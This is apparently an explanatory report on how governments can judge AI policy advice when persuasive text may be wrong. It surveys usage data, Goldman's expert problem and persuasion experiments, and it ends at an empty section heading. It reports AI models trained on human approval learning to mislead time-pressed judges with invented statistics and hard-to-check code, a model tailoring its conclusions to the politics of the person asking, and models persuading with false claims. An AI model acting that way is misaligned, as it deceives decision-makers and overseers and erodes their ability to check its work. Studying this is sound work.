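# Evaluating AI advisors in government when persuasive advice may be wrong

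## Policy advice, correctness and what a convincing text shows

Governments rely on written policy advice, meaning any text that sets out facts, expected effects and options for a public decision, usually with a recommendation. An analyst in a ministry, a city hall or a regulator gathers evidence and writes the advice. Someone with the authority to decide then reads it and either acts on it or sends it back. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, large language models (computer systems that generate text on request) have been used for a growing part of this work. An AI advisor is a language model, or a tool that runs on one, whose output a public body uses as advice on what it should do.

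The persuasiveness of such a text is how far it moves readers towards accepting its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is right. The text is correct if its facts, sources, inferences and forecasts hold up under an independent check. A minister who has forty pages to read before a morning meeting has no time for that check and has to guess from how convincing the text is. That guess is more reliable when persuasive texts tend to be correct, and there are reasons to think that AI drafting weakens this link.

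### From the analyst's desk to the minister's

The Northcote-Trevelyan report of 1854, in effect the founding document of the British civil service, called for permanent officials who would "advise, assist, and, to some extent, influence" ministers. Advice still reaches ministers in much the same way. An official collects evidence and drafts a paper, which British officials call a submission. Senior officials ask why the drafter came to that conclusion, and ministers ask again when they decide. According to *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, this questioning is partly quality control and partly a way to reveal the trade-offs in a recommendation.

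Language models are now used at nearly every stage of preparing policy advice. Summarising was an early use. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* recounts the history of Redbox, a tool that the British government built for its own staff to summarise submissions and other documents. By summer 2025 it had over 6,000 users sending 30,000 messages a week, but by October the government was winding it down as commercial products such as Microsoft's Copilot took its place. Officials also use models to draft text and review evidence. At a civil service event in 2024, they gave Redbox a document on problems with the National Grid and had it summarise ideas for improvement from a report by the energy regulator.

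An official working with evidence can paste a document into a chat window, run a whole archive through a commercial model with a script, or have a statistical model map a collection that nobody has time to read. Turobov and Coyle (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, ran 63 United Nations documents through four such methods and found no technical criterion for choosing between them. They treat the choice as a governance decision because it shapes the evidence a government acts on.

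Some leaders consult chatbots directly. The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he uses ChatGPT for a "second opinion" on policy, which Tavares (2025) takes as a sign of a wider habit in *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy*. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day structuring his thoughts with a chatbot, usually over four or five rounds. When AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Germany and Switzerland, filed a freedom of information request for his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister. Official records probably understate this kind of use. The Institute for Government says a better-informed minister can challenge officials more usefully, but may also grow attached to superficial talking points on any subject.

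Surveys disagree about how common this is, mostly because they count different things. The consultancy Penta Group came closest to measuring advice when it surveyed 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that 27% of them say AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% a year earlier. Six in ten use AI at least once a day. The most common purposes are background research (42%), writing and editing statements, memos and reports (40%) and brainstorming (34%).

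Broader surveys of public employees count any use of AI. Semafor's *More employees are using AI, survey finds* reports Gallup polling of American public-sector workers. In late 2025, 43% used AI at least a few times a year, up from 28% in mid-2024, and 21% used it frequently. ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) gives a much higher figure, from a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. Google sponsored that survey, and only 18% of respondents thought governments were using AI effectively. By contrast, *Generative artificial intelligence in policy analysis*, a survey and eight interviews with researchers at British think tanks, found that the technology played a rather insignificant role in their work.

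Public servants can use AI regularly without trusting it. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Using it, not trusting it*, reports on 130 public-sector staff in Scotland, 52% of whom use approved AI tools at least weekly. Their trust in AI averages 4.5 out of 10, and 89% worry about its tendency to make things up. About a fifth also use tools their employer hasn't approved. The sample is small, but the combination of regular use and low trust fits a British survey in Global Government Forum's *GenAI on the rise*, where more than two-thirds of respondents saw potential for better policy development and 41.9% had encountered errors at work caused by generative AI. An official who distrusts AI in general still needs a way to identify which papers are unreliable.

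### What a policy paper contains

It is hard to judge whether a policy paper as a whole is correct, because it mixes claims that need different checks. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, argues that AI systems should separate established fact, logical inference, subjective opinion and speculation, and notes that current models often conflate them. For policy advice, it is useful to divide claims slightly more finely, into facts, sources, causal inferences, forecasts and value judgements. An imaginary paper that recommends free bus travel for everyone under 18 in a mid-sized city can serve as an example.

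The paper gives the number of under-18s in the city and the fares they now pay. These are factual claims, and they are correct if they match the world at the stated date and under the stated definition. The likely errors are in date or definition, such as an old count presented as current or fare income that leaves out school contracts. Figures like these look about right, so a checker has to compare them with the population register and the bus operator's accounts.

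The paper also cites an evaluation of free travel in another city. That citation is correct only if the evaluation exists, contains the finding, and supports it at the strength and for the population that the paper reports. Checking that the evaluation exists takes a minute and is necessary because official papers have been issued with invented citations. Checking that the paper reports the finding fairly takes longer, because somebody must read the evaluation. According to Marchal and colleagues, automated tests of AI systems still largely check whether claims trace back to a retrieved text and whether the citations are right.

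The paper uses the evaluation to claim that free travel raised school attendance by four percentage points. This claim depends on what attendance would have been without free travel, which nobody observed. Correctness here means that the evidence justifies the confidence with which the paper states the claim. A reviewer would ask whether the evaluation had a comparison group, what else changed in the same year, and whether the effect would carry over to a city with fewer buses. Competent reviewers can disagree in good faith, so a fair answer key (answers that people establish independently of the advisor) may have to record a range. Some relevant knowledge also isn't in any document. The Institute for Government gives the example of hospital efficiency, where a policy's effect depends on which parts of the system people are already gaming and on how doctors, nurses and administrators will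 react.

The advice also includes a forecast that the scheme will cost £6 million in its first year. Nobody can check this on the day the minister reads it, but almost anybody can a year later, provided that the drafter gave a number and a date. If the forecast is a probability, judging the forecaster takes a run of forecasts, because an event with a 70% chance still fails to happen three times in ten. The city will adopt only one option, so nobody will be able to check the forecasts for the others, or fully check the comparison behind the recommendation.

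Last, the recommendation rests on a view that helping teenagers matters more than keeping two night routes for shift workers. A reviewer cannot check that view against a register, but can ask whether the paper states it openly, whether the elected decision-maker would endorse it, and whether the rest of the argument is consistent with it. The reviewer can also change the weight given to each group and see whether the recommendation changes. The Institute for Government is particularly worried about this kind of judgement, because an official who accepts a model's first draft without questioning it may pass on a ranking of political principles that conflicts with the minister's.

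A paper can pass all of these checks and still mislead. Suppose every sentence in the bus paper is true. It compares free travel, half-price travel and no change, and free travel comes out best. It never mentions running the existing buses more often, which would cost less and raise attendance more. A fact-checker going line by line would find nothing to correct, because the paper implies but never states the false claim that its three options are the ones worth choosing between. To catch the mistake, somebody has to list the options without having seen the paper and then compare the two lists.

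There is some reason to expect this failure from AI advisors. The Institute for Government says that language models tend towards "standard" answers and are unlikely to suggest radical ones unless the user pushes them, partly because people have written less about the newest developments in a field. This tendency may be weaker now, since models have improved a great deal since the paper came out in early 2025. AlgorithmWatch describes the broader category of outputs that are accurate but skewed, and points out that officials following most government guidance would look only for false statements and discrimination.

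### How much being convinced shows

Suppose a department receives 100 papers, of which 80 are correct, meaning they contain no error or omission that would change the decision. Readers find 90% of the correct papers convincing, and 30% of the wrong ones. That makes 78 convincing papers, of which 72 are correct and 6 are wrong. Keeping only the papers that readers find convincing therefore reduces the share that are wrong from one in five to one in thirteen.

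The likelihood ratio measures that work. It is the share of correct papers that convince, divided by the share of wrong papers that convince:

likelihood ratio = P(convincing, if correct) / P(convincing, if wrong) = 0.90 / 0.30 = 3

Multiplying the odds before reading by this ratio gives the odds after reading. Here the odds that a paper is correct start at 4 to 1 and rise to 12 to 1, which matches the 72 correct papers and 6 incorrect ones. At a ratio of 1 the odds don't change, so a reader who is convinced has learned nothing about whether the paper is correct.

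Suppose fluent drafting raises the rates, so that 98% of correct papers and 90% of wrong ones convince readers. About 96 of the hundred papers are then convincing, and 18 of those are wrong. The ratio of the two rates has fallen to about 1.09. Readers like the papers more than before, but relying on the convincing ones is only slightly better than picking papers at random.

If the advisor then improves until 95 papers in 100 are correct, under 5% of the convincing papers are wrong. An agency that watched only this figure could easily conclude that its readers were catching the errors, when on average 4.5 of the 5 wrong papers convince them. The low error rate comes entirely from the advisor's accuracy and lasts only as long as that accuracy does. If the agency moved the same advisor into an unfamiliar policy field where only 60 papers in 100 were correct, readers would still find about 95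 of them convincing, and 36 of those 95 would be wrong. Hardly anyone would notice the change, because the number of convincing papers would have fallen only from 98 to 95.

| Illustrative case | Correct papers that convince | Wrong papers that convince | Likelihood ratio | Share of convincing papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 correct, ordinary drafting | 72 | 6 | 3 | 8% |
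| 80 of 100 correct, fluent drafting | 78.4 | 18 | 1.09 | 19% |
| 95 of 100 correct, fluent drafting | 93.1 | 4.5 | 1.09 | 5% |
| 60 of 100 correct, fluent drafting | 58.8 | 36 | 1.09 | 38% |

All the rates are illustrative, and only experiments can supply real ones. The ratio also varies between readers. Someone who knows bus finance will be convinced by fewer wrong bus papers, and any reader can raise the ratio by reading the cited evaluation instead of relying on the paragraph about it. The example shows that an advisor's accuracy and its readers' ability to spot errors are separate quantities, and that an agency has to measure both.

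### Why training on human ratings could reward sounding right

A language model is first trained on a very large collection of text to predict which word is likely to come next. It produces sentences and then whole papers by making one such prediction after another. In *On trusting chatbots*, a survey of how people decide whether to believe a source, the philosopher Magnus stresses that this training aims at text that resembles what people write on a subject, and that text can resemble an expert's without being right.

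Developers then train the model further on human ratings. Usually, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and a second model learns to predict their picks. Over many rounds, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the second model. This is a large part of why chatbots are helpful and polite. But the ratings only record what raters preferred, and raters can't favor an answer for being correct unless they can tell that it is.

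A rater who hasn't read the studies might have a few minutes to choose between two answers on whether free bus travel improves school attendance. One answer is that the evidence is thin and two small studies disagree. The other gives a definite figure, a plausible mechanism and a tidy paragraph on costs. If raters choose the definite answer even slightly more often than the evidence warrants, training on thousands of their choices steadily pushes the model towards definite answers. This can happen without any intent to deceive. In the worked example, the training raises the share of wrong answers that convince along with the share of correct ones, and the likelihood ratio drifts towards 1. At least one experiment has found that such training can mislead the raters themselves.

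Training pushes a model toward convincing rather than correct answers more strongly when raters can't easily check them. Developers can check a sum or run a program, so they can reward correctness directly on such tasks. Policy advice is mostly harder to check, because no one observes what the alternative policies would have done, and forecasts can't be tested until the following year. Marchal and colleagues describe training that rewards a model for stating its own uncertainty accurately, and research tools that compare several sources and review their own intermediate steps. Such methods can make advice more correct, but they may not make the remaining errors easier to see, which may matter more to a reader with no time to check.

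### Goldman's layperson problem

A minister reading a paper on an unfamiliar subject faces a problem that philosophers have long studied. In the *Charmides*, Plato asked whether somebody who isn't a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The modern treatment is *Experts* (2001), by the American philosopher Alvin Goldman. It considers a layperson who hears two supposed experts contradict each other and must decide whom to trust, with no personal opinion worth relying on. For Goldman, an expert has an extensive stock of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions, and the layperson has neither.

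Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that the layperson might use: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, third-party appraisals of the experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He was writing about human experts, and the five kinds of evidence vary widely in how well they apply to an AI advisor.

A layperson can sometimes judge an argument directly, by checking the premises and seeing that they support the conclusion. Often that isn't possible, and Goldman allows a weaker, indirect route. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, the layperson may take this as an inconclusive sign that the first knows more. Goldman is much warier of quickness and smoothness, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can have plenty of both. With an AI advisor, readers can still directly check whatever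 parts of the argument they are able to verify. But having a reply ready is no longer much of a sign of knowledge, because a language model will produce a fluent one within seconds to almost any objection, on either side of a dispute. Magnus explains this loss with a distinction from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans between command of a field's language and the ability to contribute to the field. A language model can have the first without the second, whereas in people they tend to grow together, because learning to talk like a physicist usually involves learning some physics.

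Agreement is where Goldman's mathematics comes in. Suppose that expert X asserts some hypothesis H. The strength of that evidence is a likelihood ratio: how probable X's assertion is if H is true, divided by how probable it is if H is false. When a second expert, Y, also asserts H, the ratio for both together is

[P(X asserts H, if H is true) × P(Y asserts H, if X does and H is true)] / [P(X asserts H, if H is false) × P(Y asserts H, if X does and H is false)]

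If Y repeats whatever X says, both terms for Y equal 1 and the expression reduces to the ratio for X alone. The terms for Y also cancel if Y follows X 80% of the time whether H is true or false, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. To count Y's agreement as further evidence, the layperson needs reason to think that Y would have been less likely to agree if X had been wrong.

Suppose the odds on H start at 4 to 1 in favour, and each expert's assertion of H has a likelihood ratio of 3. Two experts who err independently raise the odds to 36 to 1, but if the second only repeats the first, the odds rise only to 12 to 1.

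An official who gets the same answer from three chatbots has less independent confirmation than it may seem. Marchal and colleagues warn that systems which learn from overlapping data and pursue similar objectives are likely to converge, and Magnus thinks consulting several chatbots leaves the reader little better off than consulting one. That may be too strong as a general rule. Goldman accepts that a second expert adds something by examining the first one's reasons, looking for objections and agreeing only after failing to find a good one. A second model instructed to find fault could do this to some degree. But its agreement is worth only as much as its record of catching the first model's errors, and nobody can infer that record from the agreement alone.

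A degree or professional licence means that other experts tested a person and were satisfied. The equivalent for an AI model is its score on tests designed by experts, and Marchal and colleagues call for agreed thresholds of competence in each domain before wide deployment. But a model's score may become outdated sooner than a person's qualification because, as Magnus points out, a developer can retrain or adjust a chatbot between uses.

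The interests and biases of human experts are relatively easy to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A reader who knows the sponsor can roughly allow for the bias. The companies behind AI models also have interests, but a more awkward bias can come from the person asking. AlgorithmWatch had a model reply to two imaginary emails about AI regulation, one from the office of a centre-left German politician and one from that of a centre-right politician. Both asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model told the first office that the case for strong regulation was better supported, and the second that the case for caution about regulation was, both times with medium confidence. The emails differed in the worries they expressed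 as well as the names they carried, and AlgorithmWatch says that similar changes often had no such effect, so this example doesn't show how common the problem is. It should still concern a minister's office, because the bias ran towards what the reader already believed, which is the kind of bias readers are least likely to notice.

Another test had a model rate the strength of the same argument for nuclear power under two different names. The argument scored 0.78 out of 1 when it was credited to an economic research institute in Zurich, and 0.58 when it was credited to a foundation that campaigns for renewable energy. The reason given for the lower score was that such a foundation would be very unlikely to hold that view. Many people would instead give extra weight to an argument that had persuaded an opponent.

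Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the layperson's best evidence, and it also holds up best here. He argues that laypeople can judge an expert's past answers because a statement they can't check at one time may be one they can check later. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see. The same goes for whether a repair to an air-conditioning system works and how much a bus scheme costs in its first year. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things before others can check evidently knows something about the subject.

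It is hard to judge from an AI advisor's record how reliable it will be on the next question. When a human source is right about everything a reader can check, the reader can infer that it is probably reliable on the rest, since it would be an odd coincidence if its reliability ended exactly where the reader's knowledge did. Magnus argues that this inference also fails for chatbots. In 2023 he asked ChatGPT about a well-known problem in the philosophy of science and often got a good answer. When he then asked about an obscure thesis related to it, he got several paragraphs of confidently stated errors. Asked about the obscure thesis alone, the same system had replied that it had no information. Today's models make far fewer mistakes of this kind, and many can look things up, but the caution still applies to whatever errors remain. A track record is good evidence about an AI advisor when it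 comes from the same version, on the same kind of question, asked in the same way.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) rejects this approach, arguing that using Goldman's criteria well itself takes expertise, so they won't reliably lead a layperson to a better-justified judgement. That is a serious objection for a private citizen. A public agency is better placed because it can employ people who know the field to write the questions and mark the answers, and the minister then needs only the result.

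### The objection that human advice was never different

These problems predate computers. Officials have always written polished papers on weak evidence, ministers have had favourites, and consultants have known what their clients hoped to hear. Human advisers also have careers to protect, which language models do not. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's remark that an expert's demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for demeanour, as in the days of the sophists and in adversarial courts today. The Institute for Government says that checking a model's work is similar to checking another official's. AlgorithmWatch, though worried about chatbots in government, grants that bias and hidden influence have always been risks there.

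The objection that a convincing paper was never proof of anything is correct, and it is a good reason to compare AI advice with the human advice it replaces rather than with perfection. It is a weaker reason to carry on as before. A polished forty-page paper used to take someone weeks, and the author had to at least read about the subject in that time, so polish was modest evidence of work. It is now little evidence of work, because AI can produce it with almost no effort. Human errors were also more scattered. If every department drafts with the same two or three models, a mistake in one paper may recur in the paper that was supposed to provide an independent view, and apparent consensus across government may be one error repeated.

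Accountability has changed as well. Marchal and colleagues note that much of a human expert's credibility comes from the surrounding institutions, through peer review, professional rewards for being truthful and penalties for dishonesty. An official who misleads a minister can lose the minister's trust, or the job. An official who forwards a model's draft still faces those penalties, but only someone who has checked the draft can answer for it. Checking takes knowledge, and the Institute for Government points out that junior officials have traditionally built up expertise by gathering and summarising evidence, which is also the work that models do fastest. A department could end up relying more on its experts to catch errors while training fewer of them.

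An agency can test an AI advisor more thoroughly than any human adviser would tolerate. Goldman observes that a juror can't look up the track records of rival witnesses, and a minister can seldom do so for officials, who change posts every few years and whose forecasts nobody collects. But an agency can ask an AI advisor two hundred questions with known answers in an afternoon. It can also ask the same question fifty times with a different minister's name at the top, and repeat all these tests when the developer releases a new version.

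## Experiments on AI text that persuades without being right

Experiments can replace the illustrative rates in the worked example with real ones only if they record both whether a text convinces people and whether it is right. Much of this work uses members of the public, whom researchers can recruit online by the thousand. It leaves little doubt that AI text can persuade. It is harder to tell whether such text persuades just as well when it is wrong, and problems have emerged with the best-known experiment on that question.

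### Training that raised approval but not accuracy

Training on human ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), could in theory reward a model for sounding right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small language models further to win approval, then had people judge answers from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

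In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. The researchers already had the right answers, from readers with no time limit in the reading task and from a full set of software tests in the programming task.

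Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed correctness. Among wrong answers, the share that judges approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the reading task and from 46.7% to 70.2% in another. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. In the first version of the reading task, the judges' verdicts on the trained model were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random between two answers. The programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, so laziness doesn't explain these results.

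Before training, the model's wrong answers sometimes cited invented evidence that made no sense, and they might start by defending answer A and finish by defending B. After training, the model defended one answer throughout and made up statistics that looked authoritative. Its faulty programs became more tangled, so judges gave up reading them and relied on a few quick tests, which the programs passed. An official who checks only three figures in a long paper takes much the same risk.

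Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these results and found serious problems. In the reading task, the model that stood in for human raters during training was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument only for being plausible. The model being trained was given just the opening of each story, usually less than a tenth of it. In about 88% of cases, that opening did not contain enough information to settle the question, so the model could learn little except how to make its answers sound right.

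They re-ran one of the three setups with the full story, a newer language model and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. The effect reversed, with accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. Because they changed several things at once, the comparison can't fully isolate the cause. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They didn't repeat the human judging or re-run the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

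Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws were part of the design. They wanted to imitate supervision by people who can't check everything, and a rater with a few minutes can't compare every answer with a long article. They had not told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so, and they pointed out that common training software also cuts texts short. Chandna and colleagues accept that training for approval gives models an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how much ordinary training leads models to do so.

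They seem to be right about that, and nobody should use the 24-point and 18-point increases as estimates of what commercial training does. The experiments still support a narrower claim, that a model trained against a judge that can't see the evidence can learn to produce wrong answers that convince people who can see the evidence but are short of time. Training against such a judge is less artificial for policy advice than for reading comprehension, because people who rate answers on policy have probably not read the studies either. How often this happens in the models that governments now use is unknown, and results from two small models from 2023 and 2024 can't establish it.

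### More claims, and more false ones

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence because it measured both persuasion and accuracy on a very large scale. In the study, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The model was instructed to move the person towards a set position, and people rated their agreement before and after the conversation. The most advanced models were GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 3, so the results describe the AI of spring 2025. An automated checker with web access then scored the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. On a sample, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

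The checker rated 81% of the claims as accurate, which is perhaps better than one would expect from text written only to persuade. The researchers had the models try eight strategies, and the most effective was offering facts and evidence. This moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to the person's moral values did worse than the bare instruction. Persuasion seemed to depend on information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

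When told to rely on information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10 without that instruction, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. That implies nine or ten false claims in a typical conversation, up from about two. Other changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

| Change that Hackenburg and colleagues tested | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of claims rated accurate (points) |
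|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Open models: a second model picks the most persuasive of 12 or more replies | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models: training on past conversations that had persuaded people | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B: an instruction to use made-up information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The last row suggests that the false claims contributed little to persuasion. Telling a model to make things up produced more falsehoods but no detectable gain in persuasion. Across all the conditions, the number of false claims made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. They lean towards the view that inaccuracy is a by-product. Presumably a model that has to keep producing evidence runs out of good evidence and starts making false claims.

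If so, developers could make persuasive models more accurate without making them less persuasive, and the third row of the table seems to show a small example of this. More worryingly, it also implies that listeners did not penalise false claims. A paper with thirty supporting facts will tend to look stronger than one with eight, and in these experiments that impression depended little on how many of the facts were true.

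### Whether listeners notice

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can beat skilled human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, moved opinion by 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them. Extra coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, narrowed the gap but did not close it.

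The AI stopped outperforming the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. Normally it answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. Under the restrictions, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Because the test changed length, speed and number of claims together, it can't show which one mattered. Still, across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

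People in these conversations were almost entirely unable to tell when they were hearing false claims. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship. Listeners who heard more false claims felt they had learned a lot, as did those who heard more true ones. These results are roughly what we would expect if the likelihood ratio for each claim were 1.

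*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the truth has an advantage when the same model argues both sides. The participants were 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. Some talked to a model that argued against the theory, and others to one that argued for it and was allowed to lie. Both kinds of conversation changed beliefs substantially, and the truth had no consistent advantage. Participants rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative.

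Large changes of mind were more common among people who heard the case against the conspiracy theory than among those who heard the case for it, and a later correction undid the effect of the false case. The most useful result for an agency may be that instructing the model to give only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories. GPT-5.2 nearly always refused to promote them. In these experiments, the model's instructions and training protected listeners better than their own judgement did.

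### Appeal and logic in 192 debates

A paper can get its facts right and still draw a bad inference from them. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) tried to separate how persuasive an argument seems from how well it holds up logically. They built a debating platform called PERSUASIO and used it to run 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The 22 debaters were 13 computer science students and nine AI systems, made from three language models in three configurations each.

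To measure appeal, they showed online workers pairs of excerpts and asked which speaker had argued more persuasively, collecting 9,702 judgements. To measure logic, they recorded who won each debate under formal rules. Both sets of results went into a standard model for ranking competitors, in which each debater has a strength θ and

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

All nine AI systems ranked above every student for appeal. In the logical ranking, a student who had been 15th for appeal came first, and the two systems with the most appeal, both of which could look up arguments in a database, fell to 13th and 14th. The two rankings disagreed on the order of 88 of the 231 pairs of debaters, compared with about 115 expected if the rankings were unrelated.

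Robinson and colleagues conclude that rhetorical polish and logical strength diverge in language models, but their data support a weaker version of this claim. The nine AI systems took the top nine places for rhetorical polish, so almost any other ranking would move some of them down. They also did reasonably well on logic, where all nine finished in the top 14. Their average rank was 8, compared with about 14 for the students, who filled the bottom eight places.

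The logical ranking may also fail to measure logic. A debate ended when one side conceded the other's opening claim or withdrew its own, and it was a draw if neither happened within the time or turn limit. Each AI system decided whether it had conceded, while GPT-4o interpreted what the students had written. No independent judge assessed the reasoning, and no one checked whether the premises were true. A debater with a weak argument could therefore avoid losing by never giving way, and a model that tended to agree politely could lose despite having a strong argument.

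The researchers acknowledge much of this. They add that many of the possible pairings never took place, that the system ranked second for logic was never matched against a human, and that they ran no significance tests. The result for appeal is firmer, because it rests on thousands of human judgements and was nearly the same among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning judges. Scoring appeal and soundness separately is a good idea for policy advice too, but people who know the subject would have to score soundness.

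### Labels and warnings

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether telling readers that AI wrote a message makes it less persuasive. In the experiment, 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label.

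The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the label made no significant difference, even though nearly everyone who was told an AI wrote the messages believed it. Readers judged the messages about equally accurate whatever the label. The experiment could have missed a small effect, since the data are compatible with an AI label reducing persuasion by almost 3 points relative to a human label. It shows that a label doesn't make readers more sceptical in general, but it couldn't show whether a label helps them catch mistakes, because the researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages by hand.

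People may be easier to persuade in conversation when they know they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which everyone talked to a language model but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince a machine. The topics were light, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, but the same habit would be bad for ministers' offices, where much of the quality control consists of arguing back.

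More specific warnings work better than a plain AI label. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 British policy issues in which a plain label again had little effect. When people learned before the conversation that the chatbot was meant to persuade them, and could read its instructions, it persuaded them less on all 60 issues. Two studies with 3,208 participants in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a general warning that people can instruct chatbots to persuade and to be selective offers some protection.

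A warning can make readers harder to persuade without improving their judgment, however. If it halves both the share of correct papers that convince a reader and the share of wrong ones that do, the likelihood ratio does not change, and the agency rejects more good advice along with the bad. A useful warning must reduce trust in wrong advice more than trust in correct advice, so testing one requires both correct and wrong texts.

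### Persuasion outside the survey

Most of these experiments pay people to attend to an argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people instead used a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since chatbots can't force anyone into such a conversation.

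Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no evidence that the large effects from experiments have appeared in real life, even though political campaigns and intelligence agencies can use these models. The effects also fade over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in their 2026 study after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

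These findings are less reassuring for government. An official who asks an AI advisor which option to choose has started the openly persuasive kind of conversation, and a minister can act on a paper the same afternoon, before its persuasive effect fades. A hidden slant can also do harm without changing the drafter's opinion, for example if a drafting tool leaves an inconvenient study out of a summary that goes to the minister.

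### Measures of persuasion that disagree

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) gives reason to doubt that an agency can avoid the problem by choosing a model that scores low on persuasion. The researchers ran nine published automated tests on the same fifteen models, mostly with another language model playing the person to be persuaded. The tasks ranged from arguing for an opinion to persuading the listener to hand over money. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

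The average rank correlation across the eight reliable tests was 0.25, where 1 means two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Most of that agreement came from the smallest models, which did badly on nearly every test. Among the five most advanced models, the kind a government is likely to buy, the average was 0.00, though five models are too few for a precise figure.

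This is partly because a score combines how well a model can persuade with how willing it is to try. In one test, the models had to argue for a false statement. GPT-5.6 Sol got a low score because it corrected the statement instead in 64% of its attempts, but when it did argue as instructed, it succeeded 91% of the time, against 63% for the median model. A model with a low score may therefore still be very convincing when it is wrong without knowing it. Refusals don't fully explain the result, though, because leaving out direct refusals and empty replies raised the average agreement only to 0.34.

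Tests on people have a similar difficulty. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), models tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to take steps such as signing a real petition. The conversations led more people to act, but larger effects on attitudes did not reliably come with larger effects on behaviour. Packing a conversation with information was the best method for changing opinions but was less effective at producing action. A public decision is also an action, so a change of a few points on an opinion scale may be a poor guide to what a minister will sign.

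### From the public to officials

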